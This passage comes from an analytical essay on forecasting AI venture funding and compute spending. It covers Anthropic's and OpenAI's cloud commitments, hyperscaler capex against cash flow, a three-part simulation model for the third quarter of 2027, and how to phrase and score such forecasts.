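| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Only 8% of the headline total is due in the first twelve months. Spreading the total evenly to 2045 would give $47 billion a year, which is too low for every year to 2030 and too high afterwards.

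Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists Anthropic's minimum spending commitments as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and Microsoft is already waiting for capacity from others. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either side can cancel it.

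Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A forecaster who gave that part a 50% chance of being spent and the rest a 95% chance would expect spending of about $754 billion, or 84% of the total. The 95% depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what was then due over the following year, and its IPO has since raised about $81 billion before costs.

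In the short run, Anthropic may well spend more than the schedule requires. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and compute under short-term commitments came to $5.0 billion, according to Rijo's article. If the first figure includes the second, short-term deals made up about half of that spending, and a forecast based only on multi-year contracts would have left them out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth. If that estimate is well calibrated, demand will exceed the plan about nine times in ten, and Anthropic will need to buy more compute at short notice.

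### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation in July gave a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure also covers "infrastructure", so some of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition.

A forecaster can infer little about any particular year from these totals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. From that base, spending would total $600 billion over the five years if it grew steadily by about 45% a year, and $856 billion if it grew by about 65% a year. In both cases, more than 60% of the money would be spent in 2029 and 2030. A forecaster therefore can't check most of the plan before the end of 2028, and OpenAI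 has time to revise it.

Other companies' promises to OpenAI have shrunk. Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion became a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia also cut its proposed financing guarantee for a data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

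Nvidia cut the guarantee mostly by covering less of the project for now. According to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, the new version covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts out of a planned 8. The guarantee per gigawatt fell from about $31 billion to at most $28 billion. The rest of the project could still go ahead later or with other backers.

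| Plan | First figure ($ billion) | Later figure ($ billion) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | 100 | 30 | −70% |
| Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site | up to 250 | under 120 | about −52% |
| OpenAI's compute spending to 2030 | 600 | 856 | +43% |
| Anthropic's minimum payments to Google | 114.5 | 121.3 | +6% |
| Four hyperscalers' capex in 2026 | 640+ | 720–740 | about +14% |

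The two that fell were a letter of intent and a proposed guarantee, neither final. The signed contract and the capex budgets grew. That suggests giving a signed contract a much higher probability than an announcement. However, five cases are too few to estimate either probability, and journalists are more likely to report large changes than unchanged plans.

### Cash and borrowing

Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' cash capex grew by 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before investing any of it, grew by 23%. Capex can't grow this much faster than the cash available to pay for it for long. If both trends continue, capex will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, each year,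 which implies that capex was about 85% of operating cash flow when the data ended and would be 138% a year after overtaking it.

Depending on the starting point of the cash-flow fit, the crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI also estimated a date for each company. Amazon was crossing at the time of the estimate, and Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

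Fitzgerald reports that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of chip inventory. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $151 billion a quarter earlier. Another fall of that size would take the total below zero.

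A company can keep investing after its free cash flow runs out. All five hyperscalers are profitable and can draw on savings, borrow or issue shares, but investors then have more say over their plans. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Chittum attributes Alphabet's fall to missed forecasts and slowing search growth as well as to spending.

The four companies' need for outside money in 2027 can only be estimated roughly. If they spent about $125 billion in the last quarter of 2025, their operating cash flow over the latest twelve months was at most about $700 billion. Growth of 23% a year would bring it to about $910 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars of capex is likely that year, which would leave a gap of at least $90 billion. If capex followed the 70% trend, it would reach $1.24 trillion and the gap would be about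 $330 billion. Dividends and share buybacks would widen both gaps.

The trillion-dollar forecast already implies that growth will fall to about 37%. Goldman's baseline, $1.6 trillion of AI capex in 2031, implies average growth of only 16% a year from 2026. Forecasts of an early slowdown have a poor record, as Dell'Oro's shows. But if the 70% growth trend continued to 2029, the five companies would spend $3.8 trillion that year, roughly 11% of today's US economy.

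Hyperscalers can also keep spending out of their capex figures. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. Other investors account for the remaining $33 billion. Anthropic, whose capex was $482 million in the first half of 2026, has begun to equip data centres directly, with five-year leases worth $125.2 billion. Its suppliers may provide some of the financing, including up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom. If more spending shifts to outside investors and leases like these, hyperscaler capex could slow while the construction of AI data centres continues at the same pace.

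### Power and chips

The 8-gigawatt Ohio site alone would have more than four times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Running continuously, it would consume about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. According to Wang and Chen, the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 465 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, so the Ohio site would account for 15% of the increase. Either the agency's projection is too low or many of the announced sites will open late. I think late openings are the safer assumption for a forecast of the next year or two, because Microsoft has already reported such delays.

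Politics may also slow construction. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won US elections in November.

Chips can be delivered before there are data centres ready to run them. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million, or 25% fewer, if it takes two. A forecaster who uses capex to predict how much computing power AI developers will have should therefore allow for this lag.

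### Dependence on two customers

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most hyperscaler capex so far has therefore served other customers and the hyperscalers' own products. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, spread evenly over the contracts' terms, come to about $34 billion a year, less than 5% of the four hyperscalers' capex in 2026.

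The two laboratories make up a much larger share of future orders. They account for about half of the cloud order books of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to another comment under IEEE ComSoc's post. Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of the $578 billion order book that Amazon's cloud business had at the end of September. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

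If one laboratory cut its orders now, its suppliers could probably rent the capacity to someone else, because supply is tight. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Finding other customers would be much harder once two customers used most of the capacity. Forecasters can therefore treat a laboratory's cancellation mainly as a delay in 2027, but for 2030 they have to include the possibility of a fall in capital spending across the industry.

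The laboratories' income is less certain than their bills. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, but it now owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027. The hyperscalers' firmest orders therefore depend on sales that Anthropic has not yet made.

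## Building a forecast deal by deal

To forecast the full total, a forecaster can add the large deals back to the steadier series of smaller ones by estimating them one at a time. The total T for a quarter then has three parts:

T = O + (B₁ × S₁ + … + Bₙ × Sₙ) + (Y₁ + … + Y_K)

O is the money from ordinary deals, those below $1 billion. The first bracket covers n named issuers, companies large enough for the forecaster to consider individually. For each of them, B is 1 if the company raises money in the quarter and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the size of the round. The second bracket covers the K rounds of $1 billion or more raised by all other companies, with sizes Y.

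The average of T follows directly:

mean of T = mean of O + (p₁ × s₁ + … + pₙ × sₙ) + λ × y

Here p is the chance that a named issuer raises money, s is the average size of its round if it does, λ is the average number of other billion-dollar rounds and y is their average size. As with the ten compute contracts, links between the deals change the spread of the total but not its mean.

### How steady the ordinary deals are

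Crunchbase's data suits this model because it gives both the number and the combined value of billion-dollar rounds. CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026), a repost of Crunchbase's report, puts first-quarter venture funding at $297 billion. The four largest rounds took $186 billion of that, leaving $111 billion. Ten more companies raised at least $1 billion each, so deals under $1 billion totaled at most $101 billion. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that sixteen billion-dollar rounds took $108.6 billion in the second quarter. In the third quarter, such rounds took about a third of the funding.

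| Quarter of 2026 | Total ($ billion) | Billion-dollar rounds | Ordinary deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 | 297 | at least 196 | at most 101 |
| Q2 | 205 | 109 | 96 |
| Q3 | 159 | about 53 | about 106 |

The total nearly halved, while the figures for ordinary deals stayed within about $10 billion of one another. The standard deviation of the three totals is 32% of their average, compared with 5% for ordinary deals. If the ten smaller billion-dollar rounds in the first quarter averaged $2 billion, as such rounds did in the third, ordinary deals were nearer $91 billion that quarter. Their standard deviation would then be 8% of their average, and they would rise slowly through the year.

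Even a cruder adjustment, subtracting OpenAI and Anthropic from the first half, removes most of the movement in the quarterly totals. The two companies raised $217 billion of the $510 billion that Crunchbase counted in that half. The other companies raised $293 billion, or about $147 billion a quarter. The third-quarter total was $159 billion, 8% more than that average, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among Crunchbase's largest rounds for the quarter. With the two companies included, the first-half average was $255 billion a quarter, and the third quarter looks like a fall of 38%.

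By July, Crunchbase had raised its first-quarter total from $297 billion to $305 billion. Ordinary deals that were reported late probably account for much of the $8 billion increase. The forecast below is for Crunchbase's first published count.

Data from three quarters of one year can't show how ordinary deals behave in a downturn. US venture investment fell by 34% in 2022 and by another 30% in 2023, according to annual totals in the PitchBook-NVCA monitor, and neither fall can be attributed to one company. The model needs a separate scenario for years like those.

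### Which companies to name

The list should be short, because each name needs its own research. A workable rule is to name a company if its next round could plausibly reach $10 billion, about 6% of the third quarter's total. Valuation alone is a poor guide. PitchBook's June table listed the payments company Stripe at $159 billion and Waymo at $126 billion, but Stripe had raised only $8.7 billion in total, compared with Waymo's $27.1 billion.

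For 2027, the rule selects OpenAI, Waymo and Project Prometheus. Anthropic and xAI would have headed the list a year ago, but both have left the venture series. Databricks raised $7 billion and then $5 billion in 2026, so it doesn't meet the rule and is grouped with the unnamed companies.

The counts for the third part must exclude the named companies and the departed ones, or the forecast would include their money twice. This reduces Crunchbase's counts of companies with billion-dollar rounds from 14, 16 and 27 to 10, 14 and 27. If Project Prometheus raised the $12 billion that KPMG recorded, the other 14 second-quarter companies raised about $32 billion. Those 14 and the third quarter's 27 then averaged $2.1 billion each.

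As in the threshold model, the number of these rounds follows a Poisson distribution and their sizes follow a power law. The forecast below uses a tail index of 1.6 and redraws any size above $25 billion, which gives an average size of $2.3 billion. An index of about 1.8 would match the observed average of $2.1 billion, but sample averages are usually too low, so a slightly heavier tail is the safer choice.

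The $25 billion limit comes from valuations. OpenAI sold 14% of itself in its record round, a large share for a company of its size. A company selling that much would need a valuation of about $180 billion to raise $25 billion. No company in PitchBook's June table other than OpenAI and Anthropic is worth that much, though one could be by late 2027. The forecaster should check the list each quarter and name any company that reaches that valuation.

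### Cash, time and reported talks

Cash use is the first clue to when a company will raise money. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) cites The Information for a forecast burn of $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, the $130 billion would last three and a quarter years.

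That calculation depends on OpenAI's revenue forecast. The company told investors that revenue would triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. At the end of November, however, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. If 2027 revenue came to $70 billion and costs didn't change, the burn would be $75 billion and the runway less than two years.

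A company may also raise money long before its cash runs out. OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion in September, less than six months after closing its $122 billion round. Companies raise when investors are willing as well as when cash is short, so runway is a better guide to when a company must raise than to when it will.

The time since a company's last round is less useful for predicting its next one than it would be in a calmer market. Anthropic, for example, raised billions in four consecutive quarters, from the third of 2025 to the second of 2026. A simple starting point is how often each company has raised. Project Prometheus closed very large rounds in two of the four quarters to September 2026, and Waymo in one. Both frequencies are probably too high as forecasts, because companies are on the list only if they recently raised a large round. The forecast below uses 30% a quarter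 for Project Prometheus and 25% for Waymo.

Reported talks are the most specific evidence, but their figures change quickly. In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October, the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the technology fund Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Six days later, the target was $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November and was still giving investors more time at the start of December.

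A forecaster who had entered $30 billion in September would so far be $19 billion too high. Such talks should raise the forecaster's probability that some round closes, but the range of sizes should extend far below the reported figure. The date also needs a range, because if the missing $9 billion arrives in January, a data compiler could count it in either year.

### Flotation plans and PitchBook's exit model

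Once a company lists, its later fundraising no longer counts in the series, so the forecast needs a probability that each named issuer will still be private when the quarter starts. PitchBook publishes estimates of the chance of listing from its Time to Exit Model. On 30 June 2026, the estimates for listing within a year were 89.2% for OpenAI, 76.9% for Anthropic, 5.0% for Databricks and 3.6% for Waymo. The last two are low enough that a forecaster can ignore the chance of either company listing before late 2027.

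Anthropic listed less than five months later. We can learn little from one success about whether 76.9% was right, but PitchBook also publishes the model's record across all the companies it covers.

| Year | Predicted listing rate | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| 2019 | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 2020 | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| 2021 | 27.5% | 32.3% |
| 2022 | 26.2% | 10.3% |
| 2023 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
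| 2024 | 19.4% | 6.8% |
| 2025 | 20.1% | 8.5% |

The model did well through 2021, except that it underestimated that year's boom. When the market for new listings closed, its predictions became much too high and stayed that way. From 2022 to 2025, it predicted that an average of 19.6% of companies would list each year, but 8.2% did.

There are two simple ways to correct OpenAI's 89.2% for this record. One is to multiply it by 42%, because actual rates were 42% of predicted ones, which gives 37%. The other is to correct the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Actual odds were 36% of predicted odds, so OpenAI's odds fall from 8.3 to 3.0, a probability of 75%. Correcting the odds is more sensible for a company that has already filed to list, because multiplying the probability would keep even a near-certain listing below 42%. Neither correction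 uses any news about OpenAI.

OpenAI confirmed on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. On 29 June, the day before PitchBook's data date, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company might wait. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027, while Forlini says only "sometime in 2027".

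An OpenAI listing by 30 June 2027 would still fall inside PitchBook's one-year window, so PitchBook's prediction hasn't failed yet. Anthropic's shares are trading about 45% above their offer price, which should encourage OpenAI to list. But OpenAI's stalled revenue and unfinished funding round make a listing less likely. It has also postponed once already and could do so again. The forecast below puts the chance of a listing by 30 June at 50%.

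### When several large rounds fail together

The simplest version of the model draws each deal independently, so news about OpenAI has no effect on Waymo's deal. In practice, one piece of news can affect many deals. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investors reduced their commitments in a week when AI-linked shares fell sharply. On 4 December, the report about OpenAI's revenue pushed AI shares down again. Nvidia fell 8% and the computing company CoreWeave 12%, although a Senate hearing the day before had also hurt Nvidia.

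Forecasters can model the correlation between deals by defining two or three states of the market, each with a probability and a complete set of inputs. Within each state, they can treat the deals as independent. This is easier than using a correlation coefficient for each pair of deals, which would be hard to estimate from so few events and even harder to explain.

This forecast needs only two market states. In an open market, conditions resemble those of 2026. In a slump, ordinary deals fall by a third, as US venture investment did in 2022, and most large rounds fail. US investment fell in two of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, so a 20% chance of a slump is a reasonable starting point.

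A slump would make a very large private round for OpenAI very unlikely, but it would raise the chance of a small one. This is because a slump would also make a listing unlikely, as PitchBook's record since 2022 suggests, so OpenAI would stay in the venture series and still need private money.

### A forecast for the third quarter of 2027

The third quarter of 2027 begins the day after PitchBook's one-year window closes, so it is the first quarter in which OpenAI's planned listing should be complete or late. The inputs below are illustrative, and other forecasters would choose different ones.

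| Input | Open market (80%) | Slump (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deals, average | $105 billion | $70 billion |
| OpenAI raises $80–160 billion | 16% | 2% |
| OpenAI raises $10–30 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Project Prometheus raises $10–30 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Waymo raises $10–30 billion | 25% | 10% |
| Other billion-dollar rounds, average number | 20 | 5 |

Ordinary deals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $12 billion in both states, and every size within a named issuer's range is equally likely.

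OpenAI's percentages combine the chance that it is still private on 1 July with the chance that it then raises a private round. Its chance of still being private is 40% in the open market and 90% in the slump, which makes 50% across both states. If it is still private in the open market, it has a 40% chance of replacing the missed listing with a giant private round during the quarter and a 25% chance of raising a smaller one. The giant round's range corresponds to selling between 6% and 13% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

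The overall chance that OpenAI closes a giant round in the quarter is 13%, about its historical rate of one such round in the eight quarters since the start of 2025.

A short computer program can combine the inputs.

1. Draw the state of the market, open or slump.
2. Draw the value of ordinary deals for that state.
3. For each named issuer, draw whether it raises money, and if it does, draw a size.
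4. Draw the number of other billion-dollar rounds, then a size for each.
5. Add everything up and store the total.
6. Repeat 100,000 times, then count how many totals fall into each narrow band.

With that many repetitions, the random error in a probability near 13% is about 0.1 percentage points, far smaller than the errors in the inputs.

The average total is $165 billion, made up of $98 billion from ordinary deals, $28 billion from the named issuers and $39 billion from the other billion-dollar rounds. The median is about $160 billion. Both look like a repeat of the third quarter of 2026, but they describe only the most likely of three cases.

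| Case | Chance | Average total ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slump, no giant OpenAI round | 20% | 89 |
| Open market, no giant OpenAI round | 67% | 164 |
| Giant OpenAI round | 13% | 280 |

The three cases overlap slightly but remain distinct. The next table gives the chance that the total falls within $10 billion of various values.

| Total within $10 billion of | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| $85 billion | 8% |
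| $110 billion | 5% |
| $160 billion | 22% |
| $235 billion | 2% |
| $280 billion | 3% |

A chart of the forecast has three humps, with the tallest in the middle. The usual summary, a range covering the middle 80% of the simulated totals, doesn't show them. That range runs from about $88 billion to $256 billion, which includes the dips around $110 billion and $235 billion but not the peaks of the two outer humps. A total of $280 billion is more likely than one of $235 billion, but someone who read the range as "about $165 billion, give or take $80 billion" would think the opposite.

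The lower hump exists because the parts of the total fall together in a slump. If ordinary deals and the number of other billion-dollar rounds each had an independent 20% chance of a slump, and the named issuers kept the same overall probabilities, the average total would still be $165 billion. But the chance of a total below $100 billion would drop from about one in seven to about one in twenty.

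### Aircraft orders and spare parts

Economists have dealt with the same problem in other data. The US Census Bureau publishes monthly orders for durable goods, which are manufactured products designed to last at least three years. A single airline can order hundreds of aircraft at once, so the bureau also reports the total without transportation equipment, and analysts closely follow orders for capital goods excluding defence and aircraft. In July 2014, a surge in Boeing orders raised total durable goods orders by 22.6%, while orders without transportation fell by 0.8%. The next month, the total fell by 18.2%.

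The series without aircraft is a good measure of demand from ordinary businesses, as the series of ordinary deals is for startups, but it doesn't forecast the headline figure. Economists who need that forecast check Boeing's monthly order count, which usually comes out before the bureau's report. This is the named-issuer method with a much better source, because Boeing publishes its orders, while private companies seldom announce a round before it is nearly complete. The money left out also matters more in venture funding, where rounds by OpenAI and Anthropic alone made up 43% of the first half's total.

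Warehouses face a different version of the problem with spare parts, which nobody orders for months until someone suddenly needs several. Ordinary smoothing methods forecast too much just after an order and too little just before the next one. J. D. Croston proposed a remedy in *Forecasting and Stock Control for Intermittent Demands* (1972), which was to track the size of orders and the interval between them separately. Both change only when an order arrives:

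new size = old size + w × (latest order − old size)

new interval = old interval + w × (latest interval − old interval)

forecast per period = size / interval

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimates respond to the latest order.

OpenAI agreed to its $40 billion round in March 2025 and closed its $122 billion round four quarters later, in March 2026. If Croston's method starts from a size of $40 billion and an interval of four quarters, a weight of 0.2 on the new round raises the size estimate to $56.4 billion. The interval estimate stays at four quarters, so the forecast is $14.1 billion a quarter. Croston's ratio is slightly too high on average, so Syntetos and Boylan later proposed multiplying it by 1 − w/2, where w is the weight. This lowers the forecast to $12.7 billion. The three-part model's average for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2027 is of a similar size,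 at $18 billion.

An average is enough for a warehouse that restocks every month, but it describes OpenAI's next quarter poorly because the most likely amount is zero. Croston's method also updates its forecast only when an order arrives, so if OpenAI went public and stopped raising private rounds, the method would keep forecasting $14 billion a quarter indefinitely. A later version by Teunter, Syntetos and Babai updates the probability of an order in every period, including those without one, so the forecast falls when orders stop. But it would start to fall only after a period without a deal, while a forecaster who reads the news can set the probability to zero on the day OpenAI goes public.

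### Whether judgement only moves the guesswork

One objection is that nobody can know that OpenAI has a 16% chance of a giant round in an open market. The model may only replace a guess about the total with guesses about the inputs, which look more scientific than they are.

Simpler methods rely on the same kind of guesses but don't show them. The average of Crunchbase's totals for the first three quarters of 2026 is $220 billion, of which $88 billion came from rounds of more than $10 billion. Anyone who uses that average as a forecast assumes that such rounds will continue at the same pace. Few people would defend that assumption if it were stated, because two of the five companies that raised those rounds, Anthropic and xAI, can no longer do so. The three-part model forecasts $28 billion a quarter from such rounds, and critics can see and replace the probabilities behind that figure.

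The model also limits how much the forecast depends on judgement about individual companies. Ordinary deals supply about 60% of the average total, and their level comes from recent data. The judged chances for the named issuers account for 17%, but they matter more for the upper end of the range. If the open-market chance of a giant OpenAI round were 6% instead of 16%, the average total would fall by about $10 billion and the median by only about $3 billion, but the 90th percentile would fall from $256 billion to about $200 billion. Two forecasters who disagree about the top of the range can therefore trace their disagreement to OpenAI and look for evidence about it.

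A deal-by-deal forecast also makes it clear which entries to change when news arrives. If OpenAI lists in May 2027, both of its rows become zero, the upper hump disappears, and the ordinary deals stay the same. If it postpones again, its chance of still being private rises and the upper hump grows. A trend line would change only after a compiler had published a total that reflected the news.

The model doesn't correct every error of judgement. The 20% chance of a slump affects every row at once and is based on two bad years in nine. An optimistic forecaster is likely to be optimistic about every company on the list, and running the simulation more times won't fix that. Choosing which companies to list is also a judgement, and PitchBook-NVCA expects new companies able to raise very large sums to emerge in the next few quarters. If one of them raised $60 billion before it was on the list, the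 model would have given that round no chance, because it caps unnamed companies at $25 billion.

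## Stating and scoring the forecast

Readers usually want one number from a forecast, and forecasters usually give the mean. For venture totals, the mean depends mostly on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that forecasters know least about. The table describes a billion-dollar round whose size follows a pure power law with no upper limit. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Tail index | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
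| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 101 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | infinite |

As the index falls from 1.3 to 1.01, the median rises by about a sixth and the mean becomes 23 times as large. The fits to the 2026 rounds are too imprecise to determine which row a forecaster should use. A simulation hides the problem because its average is always finite. However, that average can change a lot from one run to the next.

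### What to publish

Quantiles avoid most of this trouble. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given chance of staying below, so the total should exceed the 90th percentile one time in ten. The size of the possible excess doesn't affect that percentile. For a venture total, a forecaster might publish the 5th, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, including the 99th but not the 1st because giant rounds can produce extremely high totals.

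It helps to give the total both with and without the named issuers. For the third quarter of 2027, leaving OpenAI, Project Prometheus and Waymo out of the three-part model lowers the median from about $160 billion to about $144 billion and the 90th percentile from $256 billion to about $173 billion. A reader who disagrees with the odds on OpenAI can start from the forecast without the named issuers and add their own estimates for them.

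A third useful output is a forecast that depends on a stated deal. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another, as a remaining challenge for AI forecasters that already match the best humans on ordinary questions. In the three-part model, the average total is $280 billion if OpenAI closes a private round of at least $80 billion in the quarter and about $147 billion if it doesn't. The $133 billion difference includes money raised by other companies, because giant rounds mostly happen when the funding market is open and other companies raise more too.

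Forecasters have to publish both conditional figures in advance, because only one of them will ever face an outcome.

### Writing a question that can be settled

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked panel members to forecast global private investment in AI in 2027 and 2030, "in billion USD". The question's source was Our World in Data. If no credible figure appeared, the answer would be an estimate made with at least three experts. Many questions about AI funding have neither a named source nor a fallback.

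The question could still be misread because it didn't mention that Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) adjusts its figures for inflation, to 2021 dollars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which supplies the data, gives an unadjusted total of $344.7 billion for 2025. That is roughly $290 billion in 2021 dollars. The $55 billion difference is larger than any funding round of 2025, and it will widen as prices rise. At least one panellist noticed the adjustment, but others may have answered in unadjusted dollars.

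Naming the publisher isn't enough either, because one publisher can carry several series. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) is a separate series, produced by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It adds mergers and acquisitions, and estimates for deals of undisclosed size. The link that LEAP gave for settling the question leads to another chart, of corporate investment by type. That wider category includes public offerings, so Anthropic's would count there but not as private investment. *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) gives a total more than $130 billion below Stanford's for the same year.

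A forecast question could read, "What total will Crunchbase first publish for worldwide venture funding in the third quarter of 2027, in current US dollars?" It would need these rules.

1. The first published quarterly total settles the question, and later revisions don't count.
2. Staged payments count in whichever quarter Crunchbase books them, even if it appears to have counted money twice.
3. Money raised in a flotation counts only if Crunchbase includes it in its venture total.
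4. If Crunchbase publishes no total by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

Voiding the question would be better than falling back on another compiler's total. KPMG's total for the third quarter of 2026 was about $12 billion higher than Crunchbase's, so the switch alone could change the answer. A conditional question also needs to specify which event dates the deal, because "OpenAI raises a round" could refer to the announcement, the signing, the closing or the last payment.

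Suppose OpenAI's $122 billion round had closed a week later and KPMG had booked it in the second quarter instead of the first.

| | Q1 2026 ($ billion) | Q2 2026 ($ billion) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As KPMG first reported | 330.9 | 227.4 | −31% |
| OpenAI's round a week later | 208.9 | 349.4 | +67% |

If a very large round is counted in the second quarter instead of the first, the answer to "Will venture funding fall in the second quarter?" changes from yes to no. The answer to whether the first quarter would beat the 2021 record of $210.8 billion also reverses. The half-year total is $558.3 billion either way, so a question about a longer period is safer, though a round can still slip past the end of a year. Asking for quantiles of the amount also helps, because no single threshold then decides the result.

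### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Here that number is a penalty, so lower is better. Forecasters should use proper scoring rules, which give them no reason to report anything but their true beliefs, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

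τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the miss if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 times the miss if it is below. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* uses a related measure, the weighted interval score. For an 80% range, the study's formula adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A forecaster can therefore see how much of a bad score came from the width of the range and how much from the outcome falling above or below it.

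The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole distribution. If P(x) is the forecast chance that the total is x or less, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, then

CRPS = ∫ [P(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

*Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) gives a second form, which is easier to apply to a simulation:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|

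Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the forecast's spread. This form requires a finite mean, because otherwise both averages are infinite and their difference is undefined. The integral form can still be finite for a power-law tail with an index between 0.5 and 1. But if the real totals had an infinite mean, a forecaster's average CRPS would not converge, however many quarters it covered.

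The logarithmic score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It ignores the rest of the distribution. If the forecast gave the actual outcome zero density, the penalty is infinite, while the CRPS stays finite. This can easily happen with a simulation if the actual total is higher than every simulated one, so the forecaster should fit a smooth tail first. The logarithmic score also doesn't suit forecasts published only as quantiles, because the scorer has to assume a density between them, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out.

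### Two forecasters and the third quarter of 2026

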